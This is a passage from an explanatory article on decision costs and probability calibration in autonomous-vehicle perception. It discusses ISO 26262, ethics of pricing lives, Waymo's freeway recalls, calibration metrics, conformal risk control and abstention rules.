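Together, the grades determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. An event with the highest grade in all three has level D, and each one-step drop in a grade lowers the level by one. The standard sets no special safety requirements for events below A. Manufacturers must design and test the system more strictly at higher levels. Gamerdinger and colleagues compare their method to this approach; theirs multiplies severity by criticality.

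Severity classes let engineers agree that a brake failure belongs in S3 without agreeing on the value of a life, years before the car encounters a particular pedestrian. But the classes can't settle a choice between two actions, because a ranking doesn't show how much worse one class is than another.

Suppose a car can brake hard, with a 30 per cent chance of an S1 injury to its passenger, or swerve, with a 1 per cent chance of killing a cyclist (S3). S3 is worse than S1, but the classes alone don't show whether a 1 per cent chance of S3 is worse than a 30 per cent chance of S1. S1 includes both minor and moderate injuries. At the values above, the risk to the cyclist has an expected cost of $130,000. The expected cost of the risk to the passenger is about $12,000 if the injury is minor and $183,000 if it is moderate. The car should therefore brake if the injury would be minor and swerve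 if it would be moderate, although the severity classes are the same in both cases.

ISO 26262 also fits misidentifications imperfectly because it covers malfunctions, and a classifier can mistake a flood for a puddle while every component works as designed. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise from a system's limits.

### Whether to weigh lives at all

In its 2017 report, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving gave human life priority over animals and property. It said that in an unavoidable accident, the software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offset one victim against another. The commission did allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but said that those who create the risks of driving must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

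These principles clearly favour stopping when someone would probably drown otherwise, but a designer who accepted all of them would still need to decide how small a chance of drowning justifies a delay.

The rule about age is also harder to apply than it looks, because age affects how likely a victim is to die. By the formula above, an 80-year-old hit at 50 km/h is six times as likely to die as a 40-year-old. A car that drove more slowly near a care home would be using age to predict harm, without valuing anyone's life differently, which seems compatible with the commission's purpose. Assigning a lower cost to a death because the victim had fewer years left would not be compatible, even though both adjustments would enter the same calculation as numbers.

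In *What should AI see?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues are more reserved. They point out that the recommendations of the German, European and international ethics commissions never explicitly mention the problem of equal error costs. They asked members of the public to set the costs instead, but neither recommend nor advise against using the results. Among other concerns, they note that no single ethical theory settles the question and that the people who choose the costs need to understand what the software does with them.

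Others refuse to put any price on a life. Immanuel Kant distinguished persons, who have dignity, from things that have a price and can be replaced by something equivalent. On this view, saving many passengers a little time can't make up for a death. The position is persuasive when someone states the trade openly. For example, a threshold of 1 in 100,000 treats 100,000 stops as equivalent to one death, which few operators would want to defend in public.

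### If death had an infinite cost

A designer who shared this view might enter infinity in the cost table. But any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. Suppose stopping at the flooded lane carries a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal rear-end collision, and driving on carries a 1 in 100 chance that a passenger drowns. Driving on is 100,000 times as likely to kill someone, but both actions have an infinite expected cost, so the rule ranks them equally.

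Assigning an infinite cost to death would work if one action carried no risk of death, but on a road there is hardly ever such an action. Even keeping the cars in the depot carries some risk, because some of the people who wanted a ride will drive themselves.

A better version of the idea compares the probabilities of death first and considers delay only if they are equal. Under this rule, the car correctly stops at the lane. But two actions almost never carry exactly the same risk, so delay would almost never affect the decision. The car would stop for every shadow where stopping was safer by even one part in a trillion.

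Any car that completes its trips in reasonable time behaves as though death had a finite cost. If it drives on despite a one in a million chance of killing someone, to avoid a stop that costs $130, its behaviour is consistent with a cost of at most $130 million per death. Someone who objects to pricing death can fairly reply that behaving consistently with a number is different from endorsing it. On this view, other reasons can still matter, such as whether the person at risk agreed to it.

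The practical argument for an explicit number is that implicit ones can conflict. Suppose one team programs a car to stop for water only if driving on has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. Another team programs it to stop for debris when that chance is above 1 in 10 million. If each stop costs $130, the first team's threshold implies $1.3 million per death and the second's implies $1.3 billion. Replacing 1,000 debris stops with 1,000 flood stops, all near their thresholds, would cause about 0.0001 expected deaths and prevent about 0.1, with no change in total delay. Someone who thinks lives are priceless has more reason than anyone to want that change, and a designer would find it by comparing the two thresholds.

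### Who bears the risk and who sets the numbers

The analysis so far gives every death the same cost. But passengers choose the trip and benefit if it is quick, while a pedestrian or road worker only bears the risk. In January 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody in the car shared the child's risk, though the crash may have had nothing to do with a misidentification.

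Harm to outsiders arguably deserves extra weight, since they didn't agree to the danger. But a company may have a financial incentive to give it less weight, because it loses customers over late arrivals but may not pay for all the harm to outsiders. If it counted only half of that harm, its threshold for stopping would roughly double.

Passengers can also suffer harm that the three-step calculation misses. One rider, Elliot Slade, thought he and his fiancée were going to die when their Waymo sped through a freeway construction zone in May. He says in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of its robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that the company gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each. Nobody was hurt in his account, so a table listing only injuries would put the cost of his experience at zero.

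The survey in *What should AI see?* tested whether people's role in traffic affects how serious they consider a self-driving car's misidentifications. Each person was randomly assigned to answer either as a passenger in the car or as another road user. Between 2019 and 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers, using a scale from 1 to 1 million to rate how serious various confusions would be compared with mistaking a car for a bus.

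| Group | Average cost of taking a person for road | Average cost of taking road for a person | Implied threshold for "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 55,000 | 5,200 | 9% |
| Other road users | 324,000 | 10,700 | 3% |
| Men | 40,000 | 5,400 | 12% |
| Women | 447,000 | 13,800 | 3% |

The thresholds assume that person and road are the only possibilities. People who answered as outsiders rated overlooking a person as about six times as serious as the passengers did, and the gap between women and men was even larger. Both differences were statistically significant. All four groups rated the two kinds of error as far from equally serious, though none of their thresholds came close to the 0.1 per cent in the "altruistic" table of Chan's earlier experiment.

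Participants judged one confusion at a time, and many may not have realised that the software would use only the ratio between their answers, so those answers don't show that the public would accept a 9 per cent chance of hitting someone. When Chan and colleagues applied the survey costs to a neural network, it found a larger share of human pixels with every group's costs. The passengers' costs produced the largest improvement, 2.8 percentage points. The outsiders had considered overlooking a person more serious than the passengers had, but they had also assigned higher costs to some false alarms, which partly cancelled out the effect.

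The paper lists engineers, companies, philosophers, standards bodies, politicians, judges and the public as candidates for setting the costs. Each has a drawback. Companies know their software best but profit from fast trips, while the public has no such conflict of interest but may not understand the effect of its answers. A transport department already has a figure for a death, but it adopted that figure for its own economic analyses, not for software that makes decisions on the road.

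Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana has said she believes society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports her comment alongside objections from Dave Cortese, a California state senator who wants local officials to have more control over the cars. To be open in this way, a company could publish how many needless stops it accepts to prevent one serious injury. Regulators and local officials could then dispute that specific number, even if they left the software to the company.

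### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway recalls are a rare public case of a company admitting that its software may have prioritized hazards wrongly. The first version of recall report 26E035, which Waymo filed with NHTSA on 17 June 2026 for 3,871 cars, already listed "inappropriately prioritizing" other hazards as a possible fault, along with failed recognition.

The wording doesn't establish that Waymo used a cost table. Its engineers could have written rules in a fixed order, for example that avoiding a fast vehicle behind always comes before staying out of a coned lane. Either way, Waymo described a fault in how the software compared dangers, and it had not described one for the flood in San Antonio.

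An invented example shows why the two faults need different repairs. Suppose a car can brake and merge to avoid a closed lane, at a cost of 5 because of the traffic around it, or drive into the lane:

| Fault | Probability that the lane is closed | Cost of entering a closed lane | Expected cost of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong priority | 95% | 4 | 3.8 | Enters |
| Failed recognition | 2% | 200 | 4 | Enters |
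| Neither | 95% | 200 | 190 | Merges |

In the first row, even perfect recognition would leave the expected cost at 4, so the car would still enter. In the second, the cost is already high, and the car needs to recognise the closure. An investigator could tell the two cases apart by checking the probabilities in the car's logs, or by giving the car a much clearer view of the cones and seeing whether it still drove in.

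Waymo began updating the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated all the cars by 29 June, according to the amended report it filed with NHTSA in July. The company addressed both faults and improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in possible construction zones. It also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

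The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo restricted its freeway driving on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

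California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and noted that the latest incidents came after corrective action for similar ones in May. The ban covers testing and paid rides, and will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, but its cars continued to operate on California's surface streets.

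On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 cars. It was still developing a permanent remedy and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, attributes the eight earlier incidents to cars that did not correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. If that is right, the autumn incidents resemble the second row of the table more than the first, and changing the priorities again would not be enough. The incidents also don't show whether the June change to priorities worked, since a car can't apply the priorities properly if it doesn't recognise the closure.

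A second recall on the same day involved a different failure, in which the software recognised a police officer's hand signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. In May, a Waymo had correctly stopped for an officer directing traffic, but when passing vehicles hid the officer, it moved off and hit another vehicle. Waymo's school-bus recall is harder to classify. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had stopped, or were stopping, for buses with flashing lights and then set off again too soon. Detecting the bus was evidently not the whole problem. The software may have wrongly classified the situation as safe, or given too much weight to keeping traffic moving.

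Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents, but eleven incidents are too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. Even if each entry independently had a 20 per cent chance of a collision, there would be about a 9 per cent chance of no collisions in eleven entries.

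## How accurate the probabilities have to be

When misidentifications can have severe consequences, a car's decisions depend on very small probabilities. On the snowy road in the previous section, a car travelling at 72 km/h should slow down if the chance of snow is above 0.8 per cent. If driving past a hazard always kills someone, the car should stop when the chance of a hazard is 1 in 100,000. A classifier's probabilities are hardest to check in this range, because hazards this unlikely rarely appear in the test data.

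In the flooded-lane table with three actions, the car should slow if the chance of an impassable lane is between 0.017 and 0.475 per cent, and stop if it is higher. Suppose the software estimates the chance at 0.1 per cent when it is really 2 per cent. The car slows, which would have an expected loss of 5 if that estimate were right. The true expected loss is 81, compared with 20 for stopping.

Overestimating the probability does less harm than underestimating it. If the software estimates 2 per cent and the truth is 0.1 per cent, the car stops, with an expected cost of 20 instead of the 5 for slowing, so an error of 1.9 percentage points quadruples the expected cost. A 30-point error makes no difference if the software estimates 30 per cent and the truth is 60 per cent, because the car stops either way.

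### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives a medical example in which about 70 per cent of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 70 per cent chance of a disease have it. Likewise, if a car's software is well calibrated, about 1 in 1,000 of the lanes to which it assigns a 0.1 per cent chance of being impassable should be impassable.

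The most widely used measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A developer sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of cases in bin b) × |observed frequency in b − average stated probability in b|, summed over all bins b

This average can hide serious errors in probabilities near zero. Suppose a car meets 10,000 lanes. The software assigns 9,500 of them a probability of 0.01 per cent, which is correct, and the other 500 a probability of 0.1 per cent when the true figure is 2 per cent. The ECE is 5 per cent of 1.9 points, or 0.095 percentage points, which looks excellent. But the car slows at the 500 lanes instead of stopping, which raises its total expected loss from 19,500 to about 50,000.

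Wide bins can hide even more error. The software might state 0.1 per cent for half of a set of lanes and 2 per cent for the other half when the true probabilities are the reverse. If one bin covers 0 to 10 per cent, its average stated probability and observed frequency are both 1.05 per cent, so the ECE is zero, although the car chooses the wrong action every time. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) calls this weak agreement average calibration, as opposed to calibration at every stated probability.

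The *Brier score* avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the hazard was there and 0 if not. However, squaring makes small errors count for very little. Stating 0.1 per cent when the true probability is 2 per cent changes what the car should do but worsens the score by only 0.00036 on average, while stating 50 per cent instead of 60 per cent worsens it by 0.01 without changing what the car should do.

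Calibration also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are useful. If 1 per cent of lanes are impassable, software that gives every lane a 1 per cent chance of being impassable is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish a flooded lane from one with a puddle. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) relies mainly on the Brier score and log loss because both penalise such uninformative predictions.

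In theory, a low ECE limits how much an agent can lose by trusting the probabilities, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes this limit as loose. It is especially loose when the possible losses differ by as much as 10,000, as they do at the flooded lane.

*EVEREST* (2026), which describes a forecasting model for rare events, shows that a low ECE may not be enough to set the threshold. For one task the model's ECE was 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. If a missed event is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. In the test, the threshold that worked best under that weighting was 24 per cent. The model may have overstated the risk between those two figures, or the test may have had too few events to locate the best threshold precisely.

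A better check is to look at cases near the threshold. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) did this in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* for a camera system that detects vehicles and people. They left the detector unchanged and trained a second model to estimate the probability that each reported object was real. On ordinary road images, the ECE of these estimates was only 0.11 percentage points. But in fog, objects with an estimated probability of about 9.1 per cent were real 17 per cent of the time. A probability of 9.1 per cent is the threshold when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the system would discard some objects that were almost twice as likely to be real as estimated.

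### Repairing the probabilities

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks can become worse calibrated even as they make fewer errors. It recommended *temperature scaling*, a simple repair that developers apply after training. The method divides the network's score for each class by the same number T before converting the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = e^(score of k / T) / Σ e^(score of j / T), summed over all classes j

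A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which class is most probable. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on images the network has not trained on.

With two classes, T acts on the *odds*, which are the probability of the hazard divided by the probability of its absence. It divides their logarithm, so it changes extreme probabilities most. In the example with 10,000 lanes, the T with the lowest log loss is about 1.27, and it makes matters slightly worse:

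| Repair | The 9,500 lanes (truth 0.01%) | The 500 lanes (truth 2%) | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | States 0.01%, continues | States 0.1%, slows | 50,000 |
| T = 1.27 | States 0.07%, slows | States 0.44%, slows | 53,800 |
| T = 1.8 | States 0.6%, stops | States 2.1%, stops | 200,000 |
| Each group separately | States 0.01%, continues | States 2%, stops | 19,500 |

The best-fitting T raises the stated probability for the dangerous lanes, but not quite enough to make the car stop. A T of 1.8 makes the car stop at those lanes, but also at all the others. A single T can't correct both groups of lanes because they need different corrections. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, can raise some probabilities more than others, but they need enough data in the range where the errors are.

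Temperature scaling also can't help if the software gives a puddle a higher probability of being dangerous than a deep flood, because the scaling keeps two-class probabilities in the same order. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains more generally why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

A well-calibrated group can contain very different cases. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that calibration controls averages, not individual probabilities. Suppose the software's average estimate of 0.3 per cent for a group of lanes is correct, but half of them have a true probability of 0.01 per cent and half 0.59 per cent. Slowing at all of them has an expected loss of 13 per lane. If the car could tell the two halves apart, it would continue at the first and stop at the second, reducing the average expected loss to 10.5.

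### How many trials a small probability needs

To check whether slowing is cautious enough for a group of lanes, a developer can count how many of them turn out to be impassable. Suppose none of n lanes does. If the true rate is p and the lanes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

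Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the number of trials without a single failure that a developer needs to support a given rate:

| Rate to support | What it would justify | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.475% | Slowing instead of stopping | About 630 |
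| Below 0.017% | Continuing instead of slowing | About 18,000 |
| Below 0.001% | Passing a hazard that always kills, to avoid a $130 stop | About 300,000 |

The rule is slightly too pessimistic for small samples, but the developer can solve the equation exactly for those. Safe software can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the true rate is 0.01 per cent, 18,000 lanes will contain 1.8 floods on average, and the developer has only about a one in six chance of seeing none. After one flood, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the developer then needs about 28,000 lanes to support a rate below 0.017 per cent.

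The trials must also be independent, which is hard to achieve. A video with 18,000 frames of the same puddle is closer to one trial than to 18,000. The three extra test drives in the Finnish grip study produced many readings but covered only three combinations of road and weather.

Developers also have to find out how deep each patch of water was. A fleet that makes half a million trips a week might pass plenty of puddles, but when a car stops in front of one, developers don't learn whether it could have crossed. If they count only the lanes that cars entered, they leave out the ones that looked most dangerous, so they need another source for the depth, such as a gauge beside the road.

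### When hazards become more common

A classifier's probabilities depend partly on how common each class was in its training data. If floods were rare in that data, its flood probabilities will be too low during a week of storms.

Elkan, whose rules for cost tables appeared earlier, proved a formula for this correction. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

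where b is the share of scenes with a flood in the training data and b′ is the share where the car is now driving. If floods go from 1 to 10 per cent of scenes, the odds rise by a factor of (0.1/0.9) / (0.01/0.99), which is 11.

| Probability before correction | Probability after correction | Best action before | Best action after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.011% | Continue | Continue |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | Continue | Slow |
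| 0.1% | 1.1% | Slow | Stop |
| 1% | 10% | Stop | Stop |

A car that skipped the correction would slow at the lanes in the third row, with an expected loss of about 45 instead of 20. Instead of correcting the probabilities, the designer could get the same result by lowering the threshold for stopping from 0.475 to about 0.043 per cent.

Moving the threshold works only if the software is also calibrated at the new threshold. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a developer can build a classifier that is calibrated at one threshold and "wildly unreliable" elsewhere. Such a classifier would be adequate while the harm from each kind of error and the frequency of hazards stayed the same, but nobody could rely on it if these changed.

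The formula assumes that floods and puddles each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. This may be false in a storm, since rain on the lens can change how both look. If the software already uses flash flood warnings as an input, its probability of a flood will have risen with the warning, so multiplying the odds by 11 would count the warning twice and exaggerate the danger.

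The car also needs an estimate of the new frequency before anyone has inspected the roads. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) presents a method for estimating how common each class has become after deployment. The method also assumes that each class still looks the same.

### Costs applied during training

Severity weights in training, like those for Ferzana's simulated robot, also change the probabilities the software outputs. If every flooded example counts w times, the software learns as though floods were w times as common, and the odds it outputs rise by a factor of about w. With a weight of 500, a lane with a 0.1 per cent chance of being flooded gets an output probability of about 33 per cent.

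If the car then applies its cost table to this figure, it counts the severity twice. A lane with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would have a stated probability of about 0.5 per cent, just above the threshold for stopping. The car would stop at a cost of 20, when continuing would have an expected cost of 0.1. The designer can undo the weighting by dividing the stated odds by w before using the cost table.

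Elkan worked out how much weighting is necessary if the severity is to enter only during training. Suppose a learning method produces classifiers that switch class at a probability of p₀, usually 50 per cent, and the designer wants the switch at p\*. According to Elkan's *resampling theorem*, the designer should multiply the number of hazard-free examples in the training data by

[p\* / (1 − p\*)] × [(1 − p₀) / p₀]

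At the flooded lane, continuing and stopping have the same expected cost when the probability of a flood is 0.2 per cent. With p₀ at 50 per cent, the factor is 0.002/0.998, or 1/499. The designer could keep a representative sample of one in every 499 passable lanes, or give each flooded lane a weight of 499. In the earlier set of 100,000 road segments with 100 floods, the first option would leave only about 200 of the 99,900 passable segments.

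Elkan proved the theorem but advises against using it to resample training data for decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, the standard methods he studied. He argues that changing the balance of examples has little effect on what these methods learn. He recommends training on the data as given and weighing the severity of each error when the agent decides. Resampling is also not enough for the flooded lane example, because it can set only one threshold and the car, which has three actions, needs two.

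Taylor and colleagues' results, like Ferzana's, support this advice. The researchers trained models for particular trade-offs between misses and false alarms, then compared them with a single model whose threshold they moved. The costs were almost identical, with ratios between 0.997 and 1.001.

Training on the data as given can still produce a poor classifier if the hazard is very rare. Elkan notes that when all classes but one are rare, a common method of simplifying decision trees often leaves a tree that always predicts the common class. Such a tree is useless for avoiding floods because it never predicts one. He suggests smoothing the probabilities and simplifying the tree less.

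### Calibration in fog, at night and in unfamiliar places

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier research in which calibration worsened under new conditions even when accuracy partly held up. A developer who checks only accuracy in a new city might therefore miss that the probabilities have become unreliable.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. DETR's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.44 on clear days and 0.58 at night, while the three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. Mahin and colleagues read the low YOLO values as a sign that these detectors' confidence remained reliable.

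That reading is too generous for a decision about safety. At night, the standard detection score of one of the detectors, YOLO11m, fell by 54 per cent, and the share of buses it found dropped from 56.5 to 16.5 per cent. Yet its ECE improved from 0.021 to 0.014. ECE covers only the objects a detector reports, so a bus it misses has no probability and doesn't affect the result. The night images contained only 57 buses, but ECE leaves out missed objects however many images are tested.

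*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compares ways of repairing calibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, from sorting photographs to reading mammograms, and tested them under real changes in the data, such as images from different scanners and geographic locations.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective repair for a single model was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the images used for calibration. About one texture for every ten ordinary images usually worked well. Adding textures improved calibration under changed conditions for every repair method they tried, and temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for such changes. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that a newer method reduces calibration error on simulated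 changes, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that results on artificial changes may not hold for real ones.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar images. A fleet that drives mostly in good weather could lose more from needless stops on ordinary days than it gained in storms. Averaging the predictions of three models improved calibration on both familiar and changed images. When predictions were averaged, the textures often made calibration worse, and calibrating each model separately before averaging worked better.

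These findings may not apply to thresholds below 1 per cent. The ECE in this study compares only the probability of the most probable class with how often that class is correct. If a network gives a road a 97 per cent chance of being dry, the ECE doesn't measure how accurately the network divides the other 3 per cent between "wet" and "flooded".

Developers can also give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* states that this works only if the same kind of image still indicates the same probability of a hazard and the original data include the new conditions. For example, giving more weight to some clear images can't make up for having no images of fog.

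### What conformal risk control guarantees

A designer may not need accurate probabilities if a method can limit the number of misses directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide such a method. The designer chooses a loss, such as the share of hazards missed, and a limit α on its average. The method then tries different thresholds on n calibration cases and picks the least cautious one that satisfies

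[n / (n + 1)] × average loss on the calibration cases + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss. The extra term allows for the possibility that the next case is as bad as it can be. If the method's assumptions hold, the expected loss on the next case is at most α, however poor the classifier's probabilities are.

The formula also sets a minimum number of cases. Even if every case has zero loss, B/(n + 1) must not exceed α, so n must be at least B/α − 1. To limit missed floods to 1 per cent, the designer needs at least 99 flooded scenes, and with exactly 99 the threshold must catch every one.

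The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The calibration cases and the next case must be *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. Random draws from the same conditions satisfy this.
- The loss must have an upper limit.
- More caution must never increase the loss, and the most cautious setting must bring it within α.

The total expected loss from driving doesn't meet the condition about caution, since more caution means fewer floods but also more needless stops. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for such losses, with an added margin that shrinks as the number of calibration cases grows.

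The limit also applies only on average, over both the choice of calibration cases and the next case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A particular flood may therefore have more than a 1 per cent chance of going undetected. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to find gut polyps in images with a 10 per cent limit, the miss rate averaged 9.87 per cent over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10 per cent.

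Changing weather breaks the assumption of exchangeability. Taylor and colleagues applied the method to their detector with a limit of 20 per cent on missed objects. A threshold they set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. In another collection of images, a single threshold for all bad weather missed 25 per cent in fog. Setting a separate threshold for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image at night.

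A car would also need to detect the current weather condition, but the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably identify fog. No threshold could recover the 11 to 18 per cent of objects that the detector never reported, so a stricter limit, such as 5 per cent, would have been unattainable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a limit that holds when conditions change, but it weakens quickly. For each calibration case, the limit rises by B times the *total variation distance* between that case's conditions and the new ones, which is the most that the probability of any event differs between the two. With 99 flooded scenes and a distance of just 1 per cent for each, a limit of 1 per cent on missed floods becomes 100 per cent. The true miss rate may be far lower, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*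 (2023) reduces the problem by giving less weight to calibration cases that differ from the current one. Taylor and colleagues point out that in practice nobody knows how large the remaining difference is.

### Scenes that fit no known class

A classifier whose only classes are "passable" and "impassable" must divide 100 per cent between them, even for a sinkhole or a lane covered in firefighting foam. Its probabilities for such a scene may look as precise as any others, although nothing in its training supports them.

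Sensoy, Saleki and colleagues (2020), in *Not all Mistakes are Equal*, argue that an agent should consider both the severity of its errors and how much evidence supports its probabilities. They mention a fatal 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a car under automated control hit a truck. The manufacturer attributed the crash to a vision system that had mistaken the white truck for bright sky.

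Their proposal builds on *evidential deep learning*, in which a network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single set of probabilities. The evidence works like a count of past observations. Each class starts with a count of 1, the network adds its evidence, and the class's probability is its share of the total. With three classes, evidence of 9 for each gives the same probabilities as no evidence, one third each, but the total is 30 instead of 3 because there is more evidence behind them.

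In the flooded lane, this makes the car more careful when it has little evidence. If the network finds 500 units of evidence for "passable" and none for "impassable", the probability of an impassable lane is 1/502, or 0.2 per cent, and the car should slow. With only 50 units for "passable", the probability is 1/52, or 1.9 per cent, and the car should stop.

Sensoy and colleagues propose going further by dividing the starting counts unequally, so that the agent leans away from classes that are risky to choose wrongly. In their example, three starting counts of 1 become 0.1, 0.9 and 2. These counts have a large effect when the network has little evidence, but the effect shrinks to almost nothing as evidence accumulates.

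Sensoy and colleagues intend the probabilities from unequal starting counts to replace the ordinary ones when the agent calculates its expected costs. This would count the severity of a flood twice, once in the probabilities and once in the costs. Equal starting counts already make the car cautious when evidence is thin, without this distortion. Unequal counts make more sense for a system that acts on the most probable label and has no cost table. Sensoy and colleagues did not test the idea, so its practical value is unknown.

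The approach also depends on the network assigning little evidence to any class when an object is unfamiliar. It could instead assign strong evidence to "passable" for a sheet of foam because foam resembles snow, and Sensoy and colleagues acknowledge that evidential methods can still be overconfident about high-risk classes. Designers could add a third state, "something else", with its own costs, but they would then need a probability for it. They can test that probability on unusual scenes they have thought of, such as foam, but those may not resemble the scenes they didn't anticipate.

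## Slowing, stopping, looking again and asking a human

A car that can't tell a puddle from a flood can slow down, stop, look again or ask a person for help. Each of these *fallback actions* has a cost in every state of the road, so each belongs in the cost table as another row, and the car should choose one only when its expected cost is the lowest. The flooded-lane table already includes slowing and stopping. Looking again and asking someone are harder to add, because their costs depend on what the car learns and on what it does while it waits.

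### Chow's rule for giving no answer

The simplest fallback is for a classifier to decline to choose a label. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, trace the classical rule for this to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose every wrong label costs 1, a correct one costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the most probable class has probability P, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − P. Abstaining is therefore cheaper when d < 1 − P, which is the same as

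P < 1 − d

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its top class has a probability below 90 per cent. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50 per cent, so abstaining isn't worthwhile if it is at least half as bad as an error.

Chow's rule assumes equal error costs, and it fails for the same reason that acting on the most probable class does. The classifier would still answer "shallow" for a patch of water with a 2 per cent chance of being deep. To allow for severity, let a miss cost M, a false alarm F and abstaining D, and let p be the probability of the hazard. Abstaining has to be cheaper than ignoring the hazard, which costs p × M on average, and cheaper than responding to it, which costs (1 − p) × F. Both are true when

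D / M < p < 1 − D / F

The table below sets D at 0.1 and F at 1, and changes only the cost of a miss:

| Chance that the water is deep | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | "Shallow" | "Shallow" |
| 2% | "Shallow" | Abstain |
| 50% | Abstain | Abstain |
| 85% | Abstain | Abstain |
| 95% | "Deep" | "Deep" |

Raising the penalty for a miss lowers the bottom of the abstention range from 10 to 0.1 per cent and leaves the top at 90 per cent. So in most of the additional abstentions, the classifier seems very confident that there is no danger.

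The range in which abstaining is best is empty unless D is below F × M / (F + M), which is always less than F. If abstaining would be worse than a false alarm, the agent should respond to the hazard.

Since carrying on is also an action for a moving car, its cost of abstaining depends on what it does in the meantime.

### What a second look is worth

If there is a 1 per cent chance that the lane is impassable, the best immediate action in the flooded-lane table is to stop, which has a loss of 20.

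Suppose the car could first take a perfect look at the water. In 99 cases out of 100, it would find the lane passable and continue with no loss. In the other, it would stop, for a loss of 20. The expected loss is 0.01 × 20, or 0.2, so the look is worth up to 19.8, provided the car can still stop afterwards.

The same calculation works at any probability:

value of a perfect look = lowest expected cost without looking − Σ P(s) × lowest cost in state s

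| Chance of an impassable lane | Best action without looking | Its expected cost | Expected cost after a perfect look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Continue | 1 | 0.002 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | Slow | 5 | 0.02 | 5.0 |
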